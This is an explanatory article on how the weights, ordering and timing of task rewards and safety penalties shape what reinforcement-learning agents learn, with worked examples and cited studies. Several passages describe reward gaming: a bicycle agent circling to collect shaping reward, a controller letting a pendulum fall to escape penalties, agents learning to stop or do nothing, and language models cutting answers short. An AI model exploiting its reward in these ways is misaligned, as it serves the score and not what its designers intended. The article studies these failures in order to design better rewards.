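# Multi-term reward functions in reinforcement learning: how the weight, order and timing of rewards and safety penalties shape what agents learn

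## Reward terms, penalties and how an agent learns from them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, walking robots, driving software and language models. Designers write the rule that computes the reward, and this single number usually has to cover several goals. A self-driving car, for example, should reach its destination without hitting anyone, speeding or braking suddenly. Designers therefore write one reward term for each goal and combine the terms, which often conflict, into a composite reward. One worry is that whatever the program learns first will dominate, so that a safety penalty arriving later has little effect.

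### Agents, policies and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the standard terms. The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step, the agent is in some state (its situation as far as it can observe), picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, such as one game or one answer to a user's question.

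The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours quicker routes even when the reward function has no penalty for time.

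Two more quantities matter for learning. The value function V(s) gives the return an agent can expect from state s if it keeps to its present policy. The advantage of an action is the difference between the return expected after taking that action, written Q(s, a), and that baseline:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage always averages to zero over the policy's own choices in a given state. A good action can therefore have a negative advantage if the other actions the agent usually takes there are better.

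### The composite reward

The usual composite reward is a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a)

Each R scores one aspect of behaviour, and its weight w sets how much that aspect counts. A task term rewards what the agent is meant to achieve. A penalty lowers the reward when something unwanted happens. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues break down Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Its reward has a task term for landing, penalties for crashing and for firing the engines, and smaller terms that reward the craft for staying upright, slowing down, nearing the pad and touching it with each leg.

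In driving research, designers often set the weights casually. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. In most of the publications they reviewed, designers simply add the terms up, which gives each a weight of 1. Others tune the weights by hand or infer them from recordings of expert drivers. The review points out that a hand-picked collision penalty is hard to interpret alone because its effect depends heavily on the size of all the other terms. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, write that the complexity of many-term rewards is one of the things that often hinder practical use of reinforcement learning.

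A toy case makes the trade-offs easy to compute. A courier robot earns 10 for a delivery, pays 0.5 for every step it takes, and pays w if it breaks a vase. The short route takes 4 steps and breaks a vase with probability 0.2. The long route takes 8 steps and never breaks one. The robot can also stop at once, which ends the episode with nothing earned and nothing paid. Without discounting, the expected returns are:

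| Choice | Delivery | Steps | Vase | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | −2 | −0.2w | 8 − 0.2w |
| Long route | 10 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns of this table are for the designer, since the robot normally receives only the total. If w = 2, a run in which the robot takes the short route and breaks a vase has a return of 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. A clean run by the long route also has a return of 6, so the two runs cannot be told apart by their totals.

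An agent needs a special design to learn from the separate terms. MacGlashan and colleagues trained agents that learn one value function per term and compute the overall value as their weighted sum, which works because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Predicting many quantities is harder than predicting one, and their naive version did clearly worse than the ordinary algorithm across eight test environments. A version caught up only after they changed how it formed its value estimates and how it reconciled conflicting updates.

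### How a reward changes a policy

Many of the algorithms in use are policy-gradient methods: they adjust the policy directly, in whatever direction raises the expected reward. The simplest case has one state and one decision, after which the episode ends. The policy keeps a score θ(a) for each action and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ_b exp θ(b)

The expected reward is J = Σ_b π(b)r(b). Raising θ(a) a little raises the probability of a at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)), and lowers the probability of every other action b at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up what these changes do to J gives

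∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a)(1 − π(a))r(a) − Σ_{b≠a} π(a)π(b)r(b) = π(a)[r(a) − J]

and so each update is

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η π(a)[r(a) − J]

where η is the learning rate, the size of the step. An action's score rises in proportion to how often the policy tries the action and how far the action beats the average. The reward enters training only through the bracket (it need not become anything the agent aims at). With many states, as Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show, the advantage takes the place of the bracket, and the update also scales with how often the policy visits the state.

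The factor π(a) makes learning speed depend heavily on the starting probabilities. Mei and colleagues ran this update on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to the best one after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy moved toward the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

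At the unlucky start, the average reward is 0.149. The score of the best action grows by η × 0.01 × 0.851 and that of the second-best by η × 0.05 × 0.751, which is more than four times as fast. As the second-best action is chosen more often, the average reward climbs towards 0.9. By then the best action has become rarer and its reward is barely 0.1 above the average, so both factors in its update are small.

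A term's assigned weight can be a misleading guide to its influence on learning. Substituting the weighted sum into the bracket of the same equation splits the bracket into one piece per term, each equal to the term's weight times the amount by which the action beats the average on that term. A term that has the same value for every action the agent tries therefore contributes nothing, however large its weight. Its effective weight, meaning how strongly it moves the updates in practice, is zero. A term that is nearly maximal whatever the agent does has reached saturation, and its effective weight is close to zero.

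*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models trained to write process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows. In one model, giving syntax 60 per cent of the reward weight produced a syntax score of 0.662, compared with 0.926 under a reward without that emphasis. A second model, from the Qwen family, responded to the weights to some extent, but always with side effects on other qualities. The weights in a reward function therefore don't reliably predict what the agent will be good at.

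### Order and timing

Words such as "first", "early" and "late" can refer to three different properties of a reward term, and confusing these properties leads to faulty arguments about penalties.

Priority determines which term takes precedence when terms conflict. A designer can express it through weights or a strict ranking. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a driving agent with four ranked goals: correct lane changes, then safety, traffic rules and comfort. The agent considers the goals in that order, each with a threshold. The ranking stays the same throughout training.

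Reward timing is when in an episode the agent receives a reward or penalty. Some driving reward functions give a reward only on arrival, while one in the same review also gives rewards at 40 and 60 per cent of the way. Step penalties apply at every step, and a collision penalty applies at the crash. Timing is the only item in this list that discounting acts on.

Training time is the point in the agent's training when a term starts to count, which often happens gradually. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walking robot while raising the penalty for falling from 0.01 to 1. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a composite reward with four terms. The task term keeps its full strength throughout training, while the relative weights of the other three vary. In the extreme case, each objective has its own training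 stage, and the designer chooses the order of the stages.

A penalty can come early in one sense and late in another, because order can refer to priority, time within an episode, or time in training. For example, a collision penalty may have the highest priority, occur at the end of an episode, and be added to the reward halfway through training. The concern that early rewards crowd out later penalties is about when terms are added during training.

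An agent may not start learning from a reward term when the designer switches it on. MacGlashan and colleagues measured how much each Lunar Lander term affected the agent's decisions, averaged over ten training runs. All the terms were in place from the first step, but the agent learned them in a sequence that nobody had scheduled. The crash penalty had a large influence at the start and a smaller one afterwards, while the landing reward made no meaningful contribution to decisions in the earliest part of training.

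### Delay, lasting weakness and permanent loss

"Crowding out" covers three claims of rising strength, and evidence for a weaker one is often no evidence for a stronger one.

The mildest claim is delay, where the agent learns the second term later than it would have without the first, but then behaves just as well. The courier robot might use the short route for thousands of episodes before the vase penalty makes it switch to the long one. A stronger claim is lasting weakness, where the agent's progress on the penalty levels off below what a different order of training would have achieved. The robot might settle at seven long routes in ten, while a robot trained with the vase penalty from the start would choose the long route nearly every time. The strongest claim is permanent loss, where no amount of further training on the full reward produces the behaviour.

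A finished training run is seldom enough to distinguish delay, lasting weakness and permanent loss. In Mei and colleagues' example of an unlucky start, learning was only delayed, but anyone who had stopped the run after 5,000 updates would have seen an agent stuck on the wrong action and might well have reported a permanent loss. To show lasting weakness, an experimenter needs a comparison run with a different order and enough further training to see the learning curve flatten. To show permanent loss, the experimenter needs a proof, or at least a reason why the updates should vanish.

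Proofs for simple problems suggest that a bad start delays learning but does not prevent it. Mei and colleagues prove that the policy-gradient update reaches the best policy from any starting scores, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The constant multiplying 1/t depends on the starting scores and can be very large, as in the 7,000-update example. The proof assumes that the algorithm knows the exact average reward of every action, whereas real agents have to try an action to learn its reward. For problems with a single decision, *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee of reaching the best policy to sampled rewards, at any constant learning rate.

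Two of the conditions matter a great deal for penalties. The first is that training must begin in every state with some probability. Mei and colleagues construct a problem in which training leaves out a state. The update in that state is exactly zero, so the policy can settle on a wrong choice, a permanent loss caused by missing experience. The second condition is that the policy stores a separate score for each action in each state, as in a table. In a neural network, many states share the same parameters, so an update that improves one objective can damage another. The convergence proofs do not cover this effect, known as interference, so choosing among the three claims for large networks requires experiments.

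### How developers train language models

Language models provide much of that experimental evidence, because developers train them in stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) adopts a recipe from an earlier project, Tülu 3, that has three stages after the initial training on large amounts of text. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule supplies the score, for example by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem.

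*DéjàQ* (2026) describes each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model generates as an action, and the text so far as the state. A complete answer is then an episode. The older algorithm PPO estimates advantages by training a second network to predict values. The newer GRPO estimates them by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing their scores.

Where no rule can check an answer, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. After supervised fine-tuning, the model writes pairs of answers and people mark the better one in each pair. A separate reward model learns to predict these judgements, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model on the reward

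r(x, y) − β[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

for an answer y to a prompt x. Here r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the language model as it stood before this stage. The part with β is a penalty for drifting away from that earlier model. Even this plain set-up is therefore a composite reward with a task term and a penalty, and β is the penalty's weight. Some persistence of earlier training is deliberate. Developers also add terms of their own: Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, trained a search agent on a reward with five components.

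DPO reaches for the same objective without a reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the best policy for the reward above has a known formula, in which each answer's probability under π_ref is multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the policy: up to a quantity that depends only on the prompt, r equals β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Call this the implicit reward. For each pair, let m be the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO minimises

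−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m))

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a strength proportional to σ(−m), where m is the margin in favour of the preferred answer. At the start the model equals π_ref, so m is 0 and the factor σ(−m) is 0.5. When m reaches 3, the factor falls to about 0.05, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin change it little. When m is −3, meaning that the model favours the rejected answer, the factor is about 0.95.

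*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that DPO saves work by training on a stored set of preference pairs, without generating new answers. DPO also has no separate reward terms for a designer to weight. If some pairs favor helpful answers and others favor harmless ones, the balance depends on how many pairs of each kind the data contain, how well the model already ranks the answers in each kind, and which kind it trains on first.

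## How large a penalty must be

When a reward function has explicit weights, they set how much harm counts against task success. The courier robot earns 10 for a delivery and loses 0.5 for each step, so a vase penalty of w = 10 makes one broken vase as bad as one lost delivery or 20 extra steps. The best policy depends only on these ratios. If the designer doubled all three numbers, every return would double and the ranking of the routes would stay the same.

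### The courier's threshold

The short route has an expected return of 8 − 0.2w and the long route has 6, so the long route is better only when the penalty w exceeds 10. Below 10, the best policy is to take the short route, which breaks a vase in one run out of five. More training would not prevent this, because the behavior is already optimal for the reward the robot was given.

The threshold depends on the building as well as on the price of vases. If the short route breaks a vase with probability q, the long route saves qw on average and costs four extra steps, or 2. The long route wins when w > 2/q:

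| Probability of breakage on the short route | Vase penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 200 |

Whether a designer should follow this table depends on what the owner of the vases wants. If the owner would accept up to 20 extra steps to save a vase, the designer should keep w = 10 in every row. At a breakage probability of 0.01, the long route takes 400 extra steps for each vase it saves, so a robot that takes the short route and occasionally breaks something suits this owner better. An owner who wants no breakages at all needs either a weight that changes with the building or a constraint on breakages.

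A penalty can also be too large. If someone blocks the long route, the robot can take the remaining route for 8 − 0.2w or stop at once for 0. When w is above 40, stopping is the best policy, so a penalty of 200, copied from a building where breakages are rare, would end deliveries here.

### When a finite penalty is enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) examines when a penalty for failure makes the optimal policy avoid failure altogether. It first distinguishes states that have failed from states in which failure has become unavoidable. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall two metres away has not crashed, but no action can now prevent the crash. In control theory, the viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. A policy is safe if it never leaves this set.

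A finite penalty is provably enough if the system is deterministic and there is an upper limit T on how long an agent can delay failure once it can no longer avoid it. Above a threshold p*, every optimal policy is safe and earns as much task reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does not make the optimal policies worse, because an agent that stays in the viability kernel (the set of states from which it can avoid failure forever) never incurs the penalty.

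The threshold comes from comparing the best doomed state with the worst safe one. Let R be the highest reward per unit of time that a doomed agent can collect, and let τ be the agent's time horizon, related to the discount factor by γ = exp(−1/τ). A doomed state is then worth at most

Rτ(1 − exp(−T/τ)) − p exp(−T/τ)

The first part is the reward the agent can gather before failing and the second is the penalty, discounted because it arrives up to T later. If V is the lowest value of any safe state under the best safe policy, leaving the kernel is a mistake whenever the doomed state is worth less than V. Solving for p gives

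p* = (Rτ − V) exp(T/τ) − Rτ

This value is sufficient but often larger than necessary, because the best doomed state and the worst safe state may be far apart.

Massiani and colleagues work through a case where the formula is exact. A robot drives along a shelf of length L at speed v. It loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can rest at no cost. If it drives off the near edge, it falls for a time T, gaining 1 per unit of time on the way down, and then hits the floor and pays p. The reward is perverse on purpose: without a penalty, a robot at the near edge does best by falling. Driving to the far end is worth τ(exp(−L/vτ) − 1), which is negative, and falling is worth the doomed-state expression above with R = 1. The robot stays on the shelf if

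p > τ(2 − exp(−L/vτ)) exp(T/τ) − τ

With the shelf they plot, where crossing takes 5 units of time, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Time horizon τ | Length of fall T | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 39.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 295 |

A short-sighted agent needs a large penalty because it heavily discounts the impact. With a very long horizon, the threshold approaches 6, because falling avoids the 5 lost by crossing and earns 1 in the air. The threshold rises exponentially with the length of the fall. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise designers to penalise the earliest sign of unavoidable failure, in this case going over the edge.

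The other reward terms affect the required penalty just as much. In one example, a simulated satellite had to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range, with a discount factor of γ = 0.6. When it received a reward of 1 at the target orbit and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty made the optimal policy safe. When it received the same reward for being near the right altitude at any speed, it could collect the reward even after failure had become unavoidable, and the penalty had to reach 111. A third reward function, which subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, raised the requirement to 136 because it gave low rewards in some safe states. The failure conditions were the same in all three cases. A designer who adds a seemingly helpful task term may therefore have to raise a penalty that was previously large enough.

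The guarantee applies only when the designer demands zero risk. If the vase owner tolerates breakages in 5 per cent of runs, the best policy takes the short route a quarter of the time, but no value of w makes that policy the only optimal one. When w is below 10, the optimal robot always takes the short route. When w is above 10, it never does, and at exactly 10 every mixture of the two routes scores the same. Massiani and colleagues prove the general point with a similar two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to cases where designers permit some risk.

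The guarantee also fails for the many algorithms that add a bonus for entropy to keep the agent exploring. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions, and a coefficient called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with this bonus, no finite penalty makes the optimal policy entirely safe, because the policy gives every action some probability. Above a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is still safe, and a designer can deploy a version that always takes that action.

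In the courier example, a higher temperature weakens the effect of the penalty. For a single decision, the optimal policy with an entropy bonus chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(return/temperature). With w = 20, twice the ordinary threshold, the robot takes the short route 12 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 33 per cent of the time at temperature 4. Raising w to 50 reduces the figure at temperature 4 to 10 per cent. Massiani and colleagues likewise found, in a small grid world with a cliff, that a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty, so a designer who raises the temperature has to raise the penalty too.

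### A penalty computed from the environment

Safe value functions require that failure be avoidable with certainty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, drop that requirement and define a safe policy as one that makes failure as unlikely as the environment permits. They look for the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe whatever the task rewards are, and bound it using two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the expected length of the longest route to the end of an episode. The controllability C is the smallest nonzero difference in the probability of failure between two policies.

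The reasoning behind a sufficient penalty is short. If the reward at each step lies between R_min and R_max, two policies can differ in expected task return by at most (R_max − R_min)D. If one of them is safer, it is safer by at least C, and so saves at least C times the penalty. The safer policy therefore always wins once the penalty exceeds

(R_max − R_min)D / C

For the courier, the reward at a step runs from −0.5 to 9.5, the longest route takes 8 steps, and the choice of route changes the risk by 0.2. The formula gives 10 × 8 / 0.2 = 400, forty times the true threshold. Most of the excess comes from allowing for any task reward within the range, including one that gives 9.5 at every step. The rest comes from defining safety so strictly that the robot may never accept extra risk, however small, for any gain on the task. If a third route lowered the risk of breakage from 0.2 to 0.199, C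 would be 0.001 and the formula would call for a penalty of 80,000 to rule out that extra tenth of a percentage point of risk, which is more than most owners would think a vase is worth.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also prove that accurately estimating the smallest sufficient penalty is NP-hard, so no fast general solution is known. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes their practical method, which avoids this calculation. The agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty for unsafe transitions, so the designer has no weight to choose. Value estimates usually start close together, so the penalty tends to start small and grow as the agent learns how much it can gain or lose.

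The experiments support the method qualitatively. In a grid world with lava, the researchers varied the chance that the agent slips and moves at random, from 0 to 0.5. A small penalty was enough without slipping. As slips became more common, the method learned larger penalties, and the agent switched from a short path past the lava to a longer one. Because the agent started next to the lava, no penalty could prevent every failure at high slip rates. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the researchers compared the method with algorithms that keep a running cost below a limit, which is often set at around 25. Even with the limit at 0, the competing algorithms collected high returns by risky routes and failed often. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less and earned somewhat lower returns.

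### Ranking several kinds of harm

A designer with several harms to rank needs several penalties. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, make each worse outcome cost a fixed multiple of the previous one. Their agents travel to a goal through a map with labelled regions, some undesirable and some forbidden. With a step cost of 0.1 and a multiplier of 20, the penalties would be:

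| Event | Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | base | 0.1 |
| Step through an undesirable region | 20 × ordinary step | 2 |
| Step through a forbidden region | 20 × undesirable region | 40 |
| Ending at the chosen place when it does not satisfy the task | same as a forbidden region | 40 |
| Ending anywhere else | 20 × the line above | 800 |

In a deterministic world, the multiplier is the number of extra steps the agent may take to avoid something one level worse. If no sensible path is longer than 20 steps, even a path of only undesirable steps has a total penalty of at most 40, so taking even one forbidden step instead is never better. Leahy and colleagues prove that a multiplier at least as large as the longest necessary detour puts the outcomes in the intended order.

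Their proof does not hold when outcomes depend on chance. The courier's detour is only four steps long, yet at a breakage probability of 0.2 the vase penalty must be worth more than 20 steps. The numbers also grow quickly. With a multiplier of 100, the same table would run from 0.1 to 100,000, and a neural network would have to predict returns across that range while still distinguishing returns that differ by one step. Leahy and colleagues say that a smaller multiplier is typically enough in practice and speeds up convergence.

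### From a safe optimum to a safe agent

These thresholds all describe the best possible policy, but a real agent has a limited number of tries and may not get near it. For example, in the building where the short route breaks a vase once in a hundred runs, w = 250 is safely above the threshold of 200. Yet a robot that tries the short route 50 times has a 60 per cent chance of breaking nothing. In that case it never receives the penalty, so the penalty would have no influence on its learning even if w were 25,000.

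Once the agent encounters the penalty, the penalty's size also affects how the agent learns. The table below shows the advantage of each choice, which determines the direction and relative size of that choice's first update, for a courier that starts out choosing all three equally often. The breakage probability is again 0.2.

| Vase penalty | Short route | Long route | Stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
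| 11 | +1.9 | +2.1 | −3.9 |
| 20 | +0.7 | +2.7 | −3.3 |
| 1,000 | −130 | +68 | +62 |

The long route is optimal in every row. At w = 11, training at first reinforces both routes almost equally, so the robot will take a long time to prefer the long, safe one. At w = 1,000, it quickly abandons the short route, but stopping gets nearly as much reinforcement as delivering by the long route, because both are far better than a likely disaster. The difference between 6 for delivering and 0 for stopping starts to matter only after the short route has become rare. *RLVP* (2026) warns of an extreme version, in which a penalty becomes the main learning signal and the agent gradually learns to do nothing.

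Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. The first row of the table suggests setting the penalty somewhat above that minimum. Massiani and colleagues also say that their analysis breaks down when a neural network represents the values, because safe and doomed states then share parameters. They leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case. ROSARL addresses oversized penalties by letting the agent estimate the penalty as it learns.

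Leahy and colleagues' penalties made it harder for policies to converge, partly because rewards were very negative in early exploration. In the experiments with neural networks, they therefore added the penalties only after the agent could reach its goals. The agents still learned to avoid the unwanted regions, which counts against any general rule that penalties added late don't work. The evidence is thin, however, because the demonstrations use the best policies from four random seeds, and there is no measured comparison with agents that had the penalties from the beginning.

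The right penalty size depends on the task and the learning algorithm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) studies agents that are penalized for triggering a safeguard, which replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Every penalty factor tested worked for balancing a pendulum, but a simulated quadrotor needed the higher ones. A low factor gave the best convergence in a navigation task where an obstacle always lay between start and goal, so the fastest actions were usually unsafe. Some algorithms largely cancel the effect of changing the penalty size. *TAP* (2026) multiplied the penalties of agents trained with GRPO by 4 and by 8, but the agents still rarely checked for danger before acting, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts.

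A larger penalty also doesn't help if it applies to the wrong event. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars it could not observe. The pillars had a radius of 3 cm in training and up to 5.5 cm in the tests. The arm lost 0.05 reward for every step and another 0.2 for every step inside a pillar. Hao then raised the collision penalty 25-fold and 50-fold, and separately tried a reward that kept the original collision penalty but also penalized the arm for coming within 8 cm of a pillar.

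| Reward | Average closest approach in training conditions | Safe success, 3 cm pillars | Safe success, 5.5 cm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2 plus proximity penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

An arm incurs no collision penalty whether it clears the pillar by a millimetre or by five centimetres, but a wider path takes more steps, and each step reduces the reward. The best policy under such a reward therefore passes as close to the pillar as it can without touching it, however large the penalty. Increasing the penalty 50-fold reduced collisions with the training pillars from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent, so the arm was learning from it. But only 2 of the 10 arms trained this way succeeded safely at least half the time with the largest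 pillars, compared with all 30 of those trained with the proximity penalty. The safer arms took paths about 19 per cent longer. Hao tested only two raised penalties, on one simulated task.

The proximity penalty also worked sooner. Half of the arms trained with it had stopped hitting the training pillars for good by the first check, at 15,000 steps, whereas the median arm trained without it took 127,500 steps. An arm penalized for getting close to a pillar gets feedback before it touches one.

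## When in an episode a reward or penalty is paid

A penalty that arrives some time after the harmful action loses part of its force. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 12 that comes ten steps after the action counts as 12 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 4.2, when the agent chooses the action. If the action also brings an immediate reward of 5, the best policy takes it, although without discounting the agent loses 7 points by it. The loss of force depends on the delay and on the discount factor:

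| Delay in steps | What a penalty of 12 counts as, γ = 0.9 | What it counts as, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 7.3 |

Massiani and colleagues point out that a large enough delayed reward can outweigh discounting, so a designer can compensate for a delay by raising the penalty. A penalty of 34.4 counts as 12 after ten steps, but as 27.9 after two and 4.2 after twenty, so the correction works only if the delay is always about the same. Penalising the agent when it acts avoids the problem, provided the designer can recognise a harmful action when it happens.

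### Tracing a penalty to its cause

Delay also makes it harder for the agent to learn which action was responsible, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose a robot spills oil at step 3 and someone slips on it at step 20. The penalty lowers the return for every action the robot took up to step 20, so a basic policy-gradient method discourages all of them. The agent can distinguish the spill from the harmless actions only after many episodes, once the harmless actions have also occurred in episodes without an accident.

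GRPO compares whole attempts at the same task, so a single score at the end gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. The method in *RLVP* uses a fixed rule to identify offending actions, such as a command that deletes files, and penalizes the tokens of those actions. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, a small language model trained this way committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for a model trained only on task success. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with about 4, so it had not simply become passive.

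Both models solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's performance. It also does not isolate the effect of timing, because the comparison model had no penalty. The full method also rewards compliant actions and starts from a few example runs. Without these additions, it did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant.

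### Per step, per event or at the end

Designers can charge for the same harm in several ways. Suppose the courier can break several vases on its four-step route. Without discounting, three possible rules give these total penalties:

| Rule | One vase broken at step 1 | One vase broken at step 4 | Three vases broken at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for each vase, when it breaks | 10 | 10 | 30 |
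| 10 at the end if anything is broken | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 for every step with broken glass on the floor | 8 | 2 | 8 |

A robot penalized only at the end has no reason to spare the other vases once it has broken one. With the penalty per step, a robot loses little by breaking a vase late, and once it has broken one, it gains by ending the run quickly. The penalty per vase avoids both problems, but it requires a sensor that detects every breakage, and sometimes a designer can afford only an inspection at the end.

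Penalizing every step can also speed up learning. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compares a reward of 1 at the goal with a penalty for each step. If all the agent's value estimates start at zero and only the goal is rewarded, every action looks equally good until the agent first reaches the goal, and getting there can take time that grows exponentially with the number of states. With a step penalty, actions the agent has already tried look worse than untried ones, so it searches more systematically. The time then grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. In a test world where the agent could only move left or right, the gap in value between the better and the worse action was 0.0485 with the step penalty and 0.0024 with the goal reward.

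A small penalty per event helped a language-model agent in much the same way. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two agents trained with identical settings, except that one lost 1/40 of the success reward each time it tried an action the environment did not allow. The penalized agent soon saw fewer repeated observations and covered more of the environment than the other, and after the first 50 training steps it also had a higher success rate.

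### When stopping early pays

A penalty per step gives the agent a reason to finish quickly, and giving up may be the quickest way to finish. Take the courier with a vase penalty of 25 and a step penalty of 0.5. The short route breaks a vase in one run out of five, which lowers its average return by 25 × 0.2 = 5. The long route is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the short one 10 − 2 − 5 = 3. If the step penalty rises to 1.5, the long route is worth 10 − 12 = −2 and the short one 10 − 6 − 5 = −1, so the best policy is to stop at once, which is worth 0.

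The sign of the per-step reward matters even when it says nothing about the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a three-state world in which the agent can move between two states until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. The best policy is to end the episode at once if every reward is −1, and to continue for as long as possible if every reward is +1. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes can therefore look competent when the rewards are −1 without having learned anything. Adding the same constant to every step's reward is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but it can change which policy is best when the agent can affect the length.

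An agent can also learn to fail because failing ends the episode and its penalties. Many simulations end the episode when a robot falls over, to save time. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) maps the total penalty for different ways of controlling an inverted pendulum, which the controller has to keep upright. With penalties at every step, ending an episode early created a false optimum in which the controller let the pendulum fall to avoid further penalties. Designers can add a penalty for ending the episode or a bonus for every step the agent stays up, though too large a bonus encourages it to waste time. A penalty per step is useful where ending an episode usually means success, which is why *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses negative rewards in a landing task.

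The size of a penalty for failing can sometimes be calculated exactly. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) describes a policy that decides when to call a simulator while solving an optimisation problem. Each call incurs a penalty of 1, up to a limit of L calls, so with this penalty alone, a policy could avoid any loss by never calling the simulator, even if it never solved the problem. An episode that ends without a solution therefore incurs a final penalty of (L − l) + 1, where l is the number of calls made, which brings the total to L + 1. The total for a successful episode is at most L, so success is always better than failure.

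*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a language model penalized for each step may also cut its answer short instead of solving the problem. Hard problems need longer answers, so a penalty large enough to matter on easy problems can outweigh the reward for solving hard ones.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

An agent that gets a reward only at the goal has little to learn from until it gets there, so designers often add rewards for progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point,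 collecting the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

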